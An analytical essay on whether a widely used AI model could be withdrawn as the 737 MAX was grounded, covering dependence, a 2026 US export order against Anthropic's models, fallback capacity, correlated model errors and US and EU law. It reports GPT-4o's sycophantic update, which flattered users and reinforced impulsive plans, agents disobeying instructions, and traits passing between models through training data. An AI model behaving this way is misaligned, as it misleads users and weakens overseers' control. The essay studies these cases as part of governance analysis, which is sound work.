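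Dependence could also be hard to reverse because people forget how to do the work. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this mathematically, assuming that people relearn a skill at a rate that depends on how much of it they still have. If almost nobody has the skill any more, recovery practically stops, and a government that lost the AI could not restore the skill through policy alone. The model implies that this happens beyond a threshold in AI capability, which the paper calls a hypothesis that long-term studies have yet to test. The paper cites aviation as a precedent for preventing the loss of skill, since the FAA already recommends that pilots fly by hand more often.

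*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to stop a system and still find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. The paper suggests that independent fallbacks, human experts and rehearsed transitions could prevent this.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett is similarly cautious about how permanent society's dependence on AI would be, and rated it as difficult to reverse. The stronger rating, "almost impossible", was reserved for developments such as the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Dependence and the influence of AI companies would reinforce each other. States might also be unable to verify that a rival had deleted every copy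 of a model.

None of these works makes the whole argument about one deployed model, but together they supply most of it:

1. Competition pushes companies, governments and armed forces to hand essential work to AI, and a large share of that work comes to depend on one model.
2. No other model can replace it at that scale, and people have lost the skills to do the work themselves.
3. No single authority can order a withdrawal everywhere or confirm that every copy is gone.
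4. Hospitals, markets, power grids and armed forces cannot pause while they change over.
5. Every month of use adds to the cost of stopping.
6. Therefore, at some point, a withdrawal would do such certain and immediate harm that nobody would order it, even for a serious fault.

The weakest part of the argument is the end of the first premise. The argument is mostly about dependence on AI as a whole, and a society can depend on a technology without depending on any one version of it. Air travel in 2019 depended on jets but could continue without the 737 MAX. For the argument to apply to a single AI model, that model would have to do more work than other models could take over, or the other models would have to share its fault.

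### The case for legal limits

On 10 June 2026, two days before the government used export controls against his company, Amodei proposed a legal power to withdraw models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared advanced AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly made. He wanted regulation modelled on agencies such as the FAA.

Under Amodei's proposal, independent testers would check every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model, or reverse its release, only if it posed unacceptable risks in these areas, and the law would have to guard against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Amodei worried that AI would soon be too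 powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and wanted checks on both. He thought stricter rules might become necessary if models came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay sets out several ways to limit the regulator, which lawmakers could combine:

- The agency could act only by suing the developer. In an emergency it might impose a temporary measure, which would lapse if a court did not uphold it.
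- It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and never on its own assessment alone.
- It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could challenge its decisions through a fast court review.

The first of these limits would give an AI regulator less power than the FAA, which grounded the MAX without going to court. The proposal was still stronger than one OpenAI had published eight days earlier. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

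Anthropic objected that the government had issued the June order without following a fair, transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had already predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to protect its own dominance. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, who blamed the order on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, agreed that Anthropic had invited government controls but still considered the order a significant step towards political control of AI.

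Many security specialists also objected. On 14 June, Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, and other security leaders published their open letter against the restrictions. SC Media reported that they titled it *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections* and addressed it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories that evening, including the chief executive of the security firm Sophos. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 two days later.

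The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders while attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Stamos thought officials were alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a software flaw can be exploited. Attackers can build on such a demonstration, but security teams also need it to understand what they must protect.

According to Defense One (2026), the letter recommended that in future cases regulators consult industry and academia, make AI rules through a democratic process, and enforce them openly with "appropriate time given to remediate". Giving a company more than the 90 minutes that officials reportedly gave Anthropic is easy to justify for a bypass that the signatories thought posed no real risk, but would be much harder to justify for a fault that attackers were already exploiting.

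Members of Congress from both parties also had doubts. On 18 June a group of House members asked the administration why it had imposed the restrictions. Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that they also wanted to know whether rival companies should expect the same treatment.

Foreign politicians worried instead that the United States could cut off their countries at will. Nolan (2026) collected their reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the suspension a "wake-up call" for any country that relied on others for its technology. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could end overnight. Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU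 to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, treated the matter as a national defence issue, because armed forces now use the most capable models in drones and cybersecurity.

The EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside, so Europe had reason to feel exposed. The dispute itself disturbed European businesses less than the discovery that a foreign government could cut off systems they used every day, with "no warning and no appeal" (Fortune, 2026).

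The French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, went further in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), calling the suspension the "kill switch" that Europeans had long feared. It pointed to two earlier cases. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after a US executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him. The council warned that keeping data and computers in France would not prevent a cut-off if the service itself was American.

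An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disagreed, arguing that the affair was probably a security problem in need of better governance and "certainly not" Europe's kill switch. Americans lost Fable 5 too, which supports that reading. But the letter restricted only foreigners, and European governments had no means of challenging it. The government shut down two models worldwide in response to a document that some of the officials involved later thought was misleading, according to a report in The Times cited by the article.

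The US government does not accept this kind of dependence for itself. A presidential memorandum from 5 June required national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system they relied on without the government's knowledge and approval. Just Security pointed out that a week later the government made Anthropic do this to America's allies.

Europe was already trying to become less dependent. On 3 June the European Commission had presented a plan to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. But only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet the plan's strong standard for European control, and the competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble". Semafor reported that after the suspension, European leaders were united in wanting their own advanced models. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that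 acting alone might give the United States more leverage for a while but could encourage its allies to rely less on American AI.

Combined, these objections make the following argument:

1. Whoever can withdraw a widely used model can harm everyone who relies on it within hours, including people in other countries.
2. A government may use this power on weak evidence, or to punish a company or put pressure on another country.
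3. Users who fear this will move to models that no foreign government can withdraw, so misuse of the power also makes it less effective in a real emergency.
4. Law can restrict the power to named risks and require independent evidence, equal treatment and a quick appeal, while still allowing a dangerous model to be stopped.
5. Therefore a government should have the power to withdraw models only within such limits.

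A US law like the one Amodei proposes would protect American developers from arbitrary orders, but it would not by itself give a French hospital any say in whether the model it uses stays online. Many European politicians see a European model as the remedy.

### Five questions

Those who want legal limits accept that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn, at least while it is new. The argument about whether it would still be possible later is partly about timing, since a model that is easy to give up in its first week may be very hard to give up after five years. The three views lead to different answers on five questions:

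1. Could other models take over the work quickly enough, and would they be free of the fault?
2. Who has the authority to order a withdrawal, and in which countries?
3. Can the work that depends on a model stop safely, even for a short time?
4. How many copies would stay in use beyond the reach of an order?
5. How much evidence should it take to start a withdrawal, and what should it take to end one?

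## Whether other models could take over the work

Airlines coped without the 737 MAX largely because it accounted for so little of the world's flying. If a withdrawn aircraft or model carries a share s of the total load, the others carry 1 − s and must increase their load by s/(1 − s) to replace it. This increase is only slightly more than s when s is small, but it is 50% when s is a third and 100% when s is a half.

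The world's airlines had roughly 24,000 passenger aircraft in 2019, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Grounding the 737 Max Eases Turbulence for Airlines*. The 387 grounded MAXs were 1.6% of them. Bloomberg counted 72 MAXs among the 2,474 jets at the three US airlines that flew the type.

| What is withdrawn | Share of the load | Extra load on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, world fleet, March 2019 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
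| 737 MAX, three US airlines, March 2019 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 737 MAX 9, Alaska Airlines, January 2024 | 20% | 25% |
| All 737s of every generation, world fleet, 2019 | about 33% | 50% |
| An AI model with 40% of all use | 40% | 67% |

These are shares of aircraft. The MAX's share of flights was probably somewhat higher, because single-aisle jets take off more often than larger ones. It was also about to grow, since Boeing's plans would have put nearly 900 MAXs in service by the end of 2019. By August, airlines had removed 41 million MAX seats from that summer's timetables, according to TTG's *Boeing 737 Max grounding drains summer seat capacity*.

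Whether other models can take on the extra load depends on their spare capacity. In the spring of 2019 the trade site AirInsight asked people in the industry how much of its fleet an airline could lose before it was in trouble. Some accepted about 10%, but an analyst at the investment bank Cowen put it at 5%. A director at a manufacturer said that Southwest normally kept about 2.5% of its aircraft in reserve and had come under strain when maintenance checks took 5% out of service. Airlines also used some of their empty seats, and the share of seats filled worldwide reached seasonal records in April, May and June.

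The MAX's 1.6 to 3% was within those limits, but 67% is far outside them. One of AirInsight's respondents also pointed out that replacement aircraft, normally easy to lease, become scarce when many airlines want them at once. AI companies would face the same shortage if a popular model disappeared, because its users would all turn to the same few alternatives on the same day.

### Alaska Airlines in January 2024

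The MAX 9 case shows how little spare capacity an airline has in the first days of a grounding. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet over Oregon. The crew landed safely, and the next day the FAA grounded MAX 9s with such panels until airlines had inspected them.

Alaska Airlines' 65 MAX 9s made up about 20% of its fleet (Rush, Koenig and Bohrer, 2024, *Alaska Airlines grounds all its Boeing 737 Max 9 jetliners*). By midday on Sunday 7 January, it had cancelled about a fifth of that day's flights. Its other aircraft would have had to fly 25% more to prevent the cancellations, but they evidently flew hardly any more than usual. United, which also parked its MAX 9s, cancelled about 10%.

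This count covers only half a day and leaves out passengers who found an empty seat on another flight. But it fits Southwest's experience in 2019, when a new timetable took about three weeks, which suggests that spare capacity may take weeks to become usable.

Boeing's customers would not have gotten many new aircraft with more time either. They were also waiting for two other MAX variants, and senior executives told The Air Current (2024) that they would probably keep those orders no matter how long the delay, because Airbus was sold out.

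### The A320 recall of November 2025

The Airbus A320 family is far more common than the MAX was in 2019. That year, the A320 family made up about a third of the world's passenger fleet. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 briefly pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft lost little height. Airbus suspected a flight-control computer called the elevator aileron computer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) later traced the computer's weakness to a software update.

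EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), issued on 28 November, gave airlines until the end of the next day to replace or modify the computer in affected aircraft. After that, an aircraft without the fix could not carry passengers, but it could make up to three empty flights to reach a place where engineers could do the work. EASA warned that in the worst case the fault might overstress the aircraft's structure.

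Airbus (2025) said the recall covered around 6,000 aircraft and announced on 1 December that fewer than 100 still needed the repair. About half of the A320 family had undergone a compulsory repair in a weekend. For most aircraft, engineers only had to reload the previous software through a cable in the cockpit. Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025) reports that Airbus first estimated three hours per aircraft.

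Several things still went wrong. Airbus did not know at any given moment which software version each aircraft was running, and its first alert had no serial numbers. American Airlines first estimated that the order covered about 340 of its aircraft, then cut the figure to 209, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). At least one large airline ran short of the devices that load the software. Some older aircraft needed a new computer, and the Colombian airline Avianca stopped selling tickets until 8 December. But IndiGo, easyJet and Wizz Air cancelled no flights because of the checks, though IndiGo had about 200 affected aircraft.

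The FAA issued a matching order for the United States. *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 US aircraft it covers might need work, at $255 each in labour. The national total would be about $140,000, not counting parts or disruption, whereas the MAX grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion.

The Airbus recall suggests that a very common type is repaired rather than left parked. But Airbus had a previous version without the fault, while Boeing had no earlier MCAS that it could safely reload. The incident was also much milder than the two fatal MAX crashes. We therefore can't infer from the recall what regulators would do if half of the A320 family had a dangerous fault and no quick repair. If the family still makes up a third of the fleet, grounding half of it would remove a sixth of all aircraft, and the rest would have to fly 20% more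 to replace them. Regulators would presumably look very hard for a restriction that let the aircraft keep flying.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

AI developers already make repairs of this kind. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's tests missed this because none measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

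By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. Switching off one user takes moments, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that returning all of ChatGPT to the previous version took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

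Users had to do almost nothing, since the restored model had the same name and behaved mostly the same way. As with the A320, going back one version worked because a recent update had introduced the fault. It would not fix a fault present in every version, or one that nobody notices until the older versions are gone. The older version of GPT-4o may also have been somewhat sycophantic, since OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk in the model for some time.

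### How much of the work one model does

A model with 40% of all use is hypothetical. Published figures vary widely, and they mostly describe companies, each of which offers several models. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models accessed through programming interfaces, and OpenAI 27%, according to Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026). A month later, Wang, Kahl and Xu of Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56% in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (2026).

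If OpenAI stopped serving all its models, the other companies would have to provide 37% more service by Menlo's figure and 127% more by Andreessen Horowitz's. The two figures measure different things. Menlo left out subscriptions and chatbots, and Andreessen Horowitz surveyed only very large firms. Spending is also a poor guide to computing load because prices per request differ greatly.

A single model's share is smaller. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), by the payments company Ramp, reports that 43.8% of Ramp's US business customers paid Anthropic in August and 39.8% paid OpenAI. Some customers paid both, so these shares can't go into the formula. The most capable and expensive lines, Opus, Fable and Sol, together handled 45% of the tokens, so any one version of them probably handled well under 40%. The rest of the market would therefore have a fair chance of replacing any one model.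 If a fault affected all three lines, cheaper models would have to handle 82% more tokens.

Many firms already use more than one company's models. The most popular figure comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that 81% of the firms in their survey used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. The 81% includes models that a firm was only testing. The survey covered 100 executives at firms with revenue of at least $500 million, and a contractor picked them from its own database, not at random. After the Fable 5 suspension, Cripps wrote in *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* that the earlier figure was 13%, apparently mistaking the 13-point rise for the starting value.

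Actual payments show much less overlap. Ramp's lead economist found in February that 16% of the company's business customers paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share a year earlier (Kharazian, 2026). Nearly 47% paid for any AI at the time, so about a third of those paid both. Ramp's customers lean towards early adopters, so the share among all businesses is probably lower.

A firm that pays two AI companies may still lack a fallback model. Kharazian suggests that engineers may prefer one model and the sales team another. If the engineers' model becomes unavailable, the firm already has a contract and an account with the other company, but it may never have tried the engineers' work on that company's model.

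### Spare computing capacity

AI has one large advantage over aviation, because withdrawing a model frees all the chips that ran it, while parking a MAX frees no other aircraft. If the developer has an older model that needs about the same computing power per request, those chips can handle all the requests, and s/(1 − s) hardly matters. A smaller fallback model would leave some capacity unused.

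The formula matters again when the work has to go to another company, either because an order covers everything one developer offers or because all its models share the fault. Rivals would need chips of their own to do the work. Developers rent many of their chips from cloud companies that also serve other models, so some of the freed chips could be switched to the rivals' models, but only after new contracts and considerable engineering.

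There is little public evidence on how much spare capacity rivals have. In May 2026 Ramp listed a shortage of computing power among the threats to Anthropic's lead, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). In June Anthropic was unsure whether it had enough for Fable 5. Its traffic on OpenRouter still rose by 29% in the week it launched the model, but a similar rise across its whole business would be much harder to absorb.

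The firms that Wang and colleagues surveyed expected to spend about 65% more on language models in 2026 than the year before. To replace a company with 40% of the market, its rivals would have to expand by 67% within days, roughly as much as the surveyed firms expected their spending to grow in a year. The rivals would probably have to ration access, for instance by limiting free users so that paying customers could keep working.

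### What breaks when people switch

Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) calls the cost of switching between the two companies' coding models minimal. Wang and colleagues think switching costs are rising, since many firms keep using older OpenAI models they adopted early that work well enough. Two first-hand accounts from June 2026 help explain the difference.

In *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night*, the developer Kondratiuk describes testing an automated workflow on another company's model on the Saturday after the shutdown. The workflow, Kondratiuk's most important, turns a software specification into a list of tasks. It did not depend on Fable 5, but the news prompted the test. Its instructions had gradually become very short because the usual model filled in the missing structure. The new model returned vague, unstructured text until Kondratiuk spent about twenty minutes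 spelling out the format and the rules.

The other failure was more worrying. One step relied on the model to call a program that fetched current data. The new model formatted the call slightly differently, so it did nothing and produced no error. The output looked plausible but used old data, and Kondratiuk noticed only because the exercise was meant to find problems.

The hardware site ServeTheHome lost a development workflow that ran on Fable 5. Its article *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 had been making good progress on the work and that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it. Better instructions may not fix that, because the older models may be less capable.

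A programmer who works with a coding tool all day reads each answer and can correct a clumsy one, so Ramp's view is plausible for that kind of use. But an automated workflow passes the answer on without anyone reading it, and this will become more common as companies hand more work to agents. These are only two accounts, from people who chose to write about their problems, but the silent failure suggests that companies shouldn't judge a substitute by error messages alone, since by that measure Kondratiuk's switch would have counted as a success.

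### Whether the substitutes have the same fault

A substitute with the same defect that led to the withdrawal does not solve the problem, even if it is capable and there is enough computing power to run it. The older 737s did not have MCAS, but according to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, so moving users to them did not remove the ability that worried the government.

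Studies of how models fail suggest that different models normally share some errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. In a set of 349 models, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, against 13% at random.

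Choosing a model from another developer helped only a little. In the set of 71, having the same developer raised the agreement between two models by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, and more accurate models made the same mistakes more often. One pair from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of cases, although neither company had announced any connection between the two models. A customer who used one as the fallback for the other would have gained almost no protection against errors.

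Picking at random is too generous a baseline, though, because some wrong answers are simply more tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this. They asked 38 models each question in ten benchmarks five times and looked at all 703 pairs of models. For each pair they took the cases in which at least one model was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then compared this with the rate expected from each model's error rate and from how strongly the wrong answers attracted other models:

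κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A κ of 0 means that two models share no more errors than expected, and 1 is the maximum. The averages ranged from about 0.09 to 0.17, depending on how different the two models were.

Tieman and Markou measured that difference without looking inside the models. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of answers together, much as a zip program does. Texts with similar patterns compress better together, so poor joint compression suggests different processes produced them. After a correction for how often each character appeared, the models furthest apart had a κ about half that of the closest ones. Comparing only the meaning of the answers had almost no predictive value. A company could use this method to shortlist fallback models, though they have not yet tested whether choosing distant models makes a system more reliable.

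The uncorrected figures may matter more to someone who needs a substitute, because a tempting mistake that every model makes is still a shared fault, even if it is statistically expected. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 67 models got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) wrong. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models failed together predicted only half as many. With 17 cases the estimate is rough, and some may be errors in the answer key, but none of the 67 models would have worked as a fallback on the rest.

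Other results suggest more independence, at least among the best models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 questions (r = 0.12), while every correlation among eight weaker models was above 0.85. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), AI-written programs tended to fail on the same inputs, but stronger models had more distinctive failures. This contradicts the trend Kim and colleagues found. The studies used different models, tasks and definitions of a shared failure, so it is still unclear whether models' errors become more alike as the models improve.

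Exam errors are also only a rough proxy for the faults that would lead to a withdrawal. *Blind Spots* (2026) comes closer because it studied agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The most common problems for every model, large or small, included repeating steps, disobeying the task's instructions and failing to check the work properly. If a developer withdrew an agent for ignoring instructions, its replacement would probably ignore them too, perhaps more often.

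A fault could also spread from one model to another through training, since developers often train models on text that other models wrote. In a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a model told to love cats generated only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. If dangerous traits spread this way, a replacement model could inherit the fault without any visible trace in its training data.

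Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, but disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions. In one setting, a model trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those from training, and in 13% when there were none. The rate before training was 9%. The tests covered only small open-weight models, and Cloud and colleagues had also seen the effect in OpenAI's models, whose training method is not public. This route therefore isn't ruled out, but it looks minor.

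How widely models share a fault probably depends on its cause. OpenAI's April update became sycophantic because of the training signals that one company chose, and the previous version was better. A dangerous ability such as finding software flaws comes with general skill, so any model good enough to take over the work is likely to have it too. Developers can still add stronger safeguards to the replacement, as Anthropic did with the classifier for Fable 5, but then the safeguards, rather than the change of model, solve the problem.

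### A test that would settle it

A planned switch would answer most of these questions. The developer of a widely used model could agree with a large, varied group of customers to turn it off for a day and send their work to fallback models the customers had chosen. People would then check a sample of the results, because some failures would not show up as errors. The main result would be the share of the usual work that the fallbacks finished on time and to the usual standard.

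The developer would also have to run the inputs that exposed the fault through each fallback model and count how often the fault reappeared. Anthropic did this for the flaws in Amazon's report, but only after the shutdown. For a fair estimate, an independent tester would need to repeat the test with many past faults of different kinds. The trial group should be large enough to strain the rivals' servers, since a fallback that can serve a hundred companies may not have the capacity for a hundred thousand.

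## Who has the authority to order a withdrawal

A developer could run such a trial without a government's permission, because it controls its own servers and is bound only by its contracts with customers. A government needs legal authority to force an unwilling developer to switch off a model. In June 2026 Anthropic kept Fable 5 running until the Commerce Department sent an order. It remains unclear whether the department had the authority to send it, whereas the FAA clearly had the authority to ground the 737 MAX.

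### How the law divides power over aircraft

The FAA based its March 2019 order on two provisions. Under 49 U.S.C. 40113(a), the FAA's administrator can issue orders and regulations to carry out the agency's safety duties. Under 49 U.S.C. 46105(c), such an order can take effect immediately if the administrator determines that an air safety emergency requires immediate action. Because the law doesn't require proof of a defect, the FAA could act on the similarities between the two crashes while investigators were still looking for the cause.

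US law also bars civil aircraft from flying without a certificate of airworthiness. A regulator that grounds an aircraft therefore suspends a permission. AI developers in the United States need no certificate to release a model, so a government that wants a model withdrawn must find a law that restricts what the developer is already free to do.

Countries divide power over aircraft by territory. Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, each state has sovereignty over its own airspace and may close it at once for public safety, as long as it treats all other countries' aircraft alike. Airlines can also ground their own aircraft, and Piechowicz's *Grounding* names airlines and sovereign states as the parties that usually order groundings. The FAA could not have stopped a Chinese airline from flying the MAX within China. But each regulator had clear power within its own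 borders, so countries could ban the MAX one after another without waiting for the FAA.

### The export rules behind the June letter

Congress had passed no law for withdrawing an AI model, so the Commerce Department used its power over exports, which comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies that power through the Export Administration Regulations.

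According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department's earlier "is informed" letters named particular customers, and public rules often followed. The June letter was the first to apply to every foreign national in the world.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes to countries including China, Russia and Venezuela, which does not obviously justify cutting off a Canadian hospital. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits an advanced AI model better but covers only exports, so the order's legality depends on whether a foreigner's use of a hosted model counts as an export.

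### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Three things might count as the export: the model's weights, its answers, or access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself, so sending them abroad would clearly be an export. Giving them to a foreigner inside the United States would also be an export under the "deemed export" rule. But the weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers, so Rozenshtein concluded that a control on them would affect foreign employees at Anthropic and not ordinary users.

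A model's answers do reach the user. The export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thought this arguably covers answers that would help with a cyberattack. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick restricted the two models as a whole, without naming any type of answer or any controlled item that the answers might help build.

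The order cut off access to the running model, which is where the government's case is weakest. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because such access doesn't reveal the technology. Someone using Fable 5 types a request and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code. Treating that as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch", according to the Harvard essay.

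The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule exempts the version of ordinary software that runs on a computer, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. This comparison may understate the risk, since Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models. But because distillation takes so many requests, it would justify a limit on heavy use better than a ban on every foreigner.

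Rozenshtein is often cited for the view that the order was lawful, but called the authority only "plausible" and doubted that remote use is an export. Rozenshtein argued that the government could defend a complete ban only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards did not reliably block dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay came later, could examine the provisions Lutnick had cited, and found the legal basis "novel and uncertain".

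Other laws would not have helped the government much more. The Biden administration had put model weights on the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. The Treasury can restrict some cloud services through sanctions, but the sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, and Fable 5 had been open to the public for three days.

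The order may also have put duties on Anthropic's customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a company might itself be exporting if its software let foreign employees use the models indirectly. Even if Anthropic could have checked its own users' nationality, every business that had built Fable 5 into a product might have needed to do the same.

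### What the courts and Congress did

Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes litigation software and a customer of Anthropic, sued the government over the order in Washington on 23 June, as reported in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export law and other statutes. It also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral" to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

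Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which gave Legion the access it wanted and left the judge little to decide. No ruling on the order's legality has become public, so the next developer to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty Anthropic did.

That developer would also have fewer grounds for a challenge in court than an airline has against the FAA. A federal appeals court can review a grounding, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under the act from the usual law on court review of agencies. This largely limits a challenger to arguing that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

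Anthropic's other dispute with the government in 2026 suggests how long a full case can take. When the government labelled the company a supply chain risk, on 27 February and 3 March, it also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation on 27 August for violating Anthropic's constitutional rights. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's evidence as "slim". The final ruling came six months after the government first acted, whereas the Fable 5 suspension lasted 19 days. A court might have issued a temporary order sooner, but a company that needs its model back within weeks has good reason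 to negotiate instead.

Congress has considered closing the gap in the export law. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 on 12 January for a bill that would let BIS control remote access to restricted technology. Rozenshtein took the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. According to the Office of Sen. Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the Senate version's sponsors also said that the law does not explicitly address it. This doesn't prove that BIS lacks the power, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power an agency may already have.

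After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). It was still moving through Congress on 30 July, when Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

The main purpose of the Remote Access Security Act is to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips over the internet. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly even for that purpose. A definition written for rented computing power might not cover a person asking a chatbot a question, so the bill could pass and still leave the legality of another June letter in doubt. The Commerce Department's interim rule of November 2026 also deals with chips and not with the use of models (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*).

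### The European Union's power over models

The European Union's AI Act expressly provides for withdrawing an AI model. It gives the European Commission, through its AI Office, direct supervision of general-purpose models, meaning those that can do many different tasks. The Commission's powers over the developers of these models took effect on 2 August 2026.

The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act, and can evaluate a model and require access to it under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer meet its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A developer that refuses such a request can be fined under Article 101, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

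The Act defines "withdraw" and "recall" only for finished AI systems. Withdrawing a system stops its further supply, and recalling it also ends its use by customers who already have it. For a hosted model, either would presumably mean that users in the EU lose access.

The legal test is broad. The Commission can request a withdrawal where it is "necessary and appropriate", and the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Oddly, the test for the milder step of reducing a risk is stricter, since the Commission can require it only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. EU courts would probably still expect a withdrawal to be proportionate to the danger.

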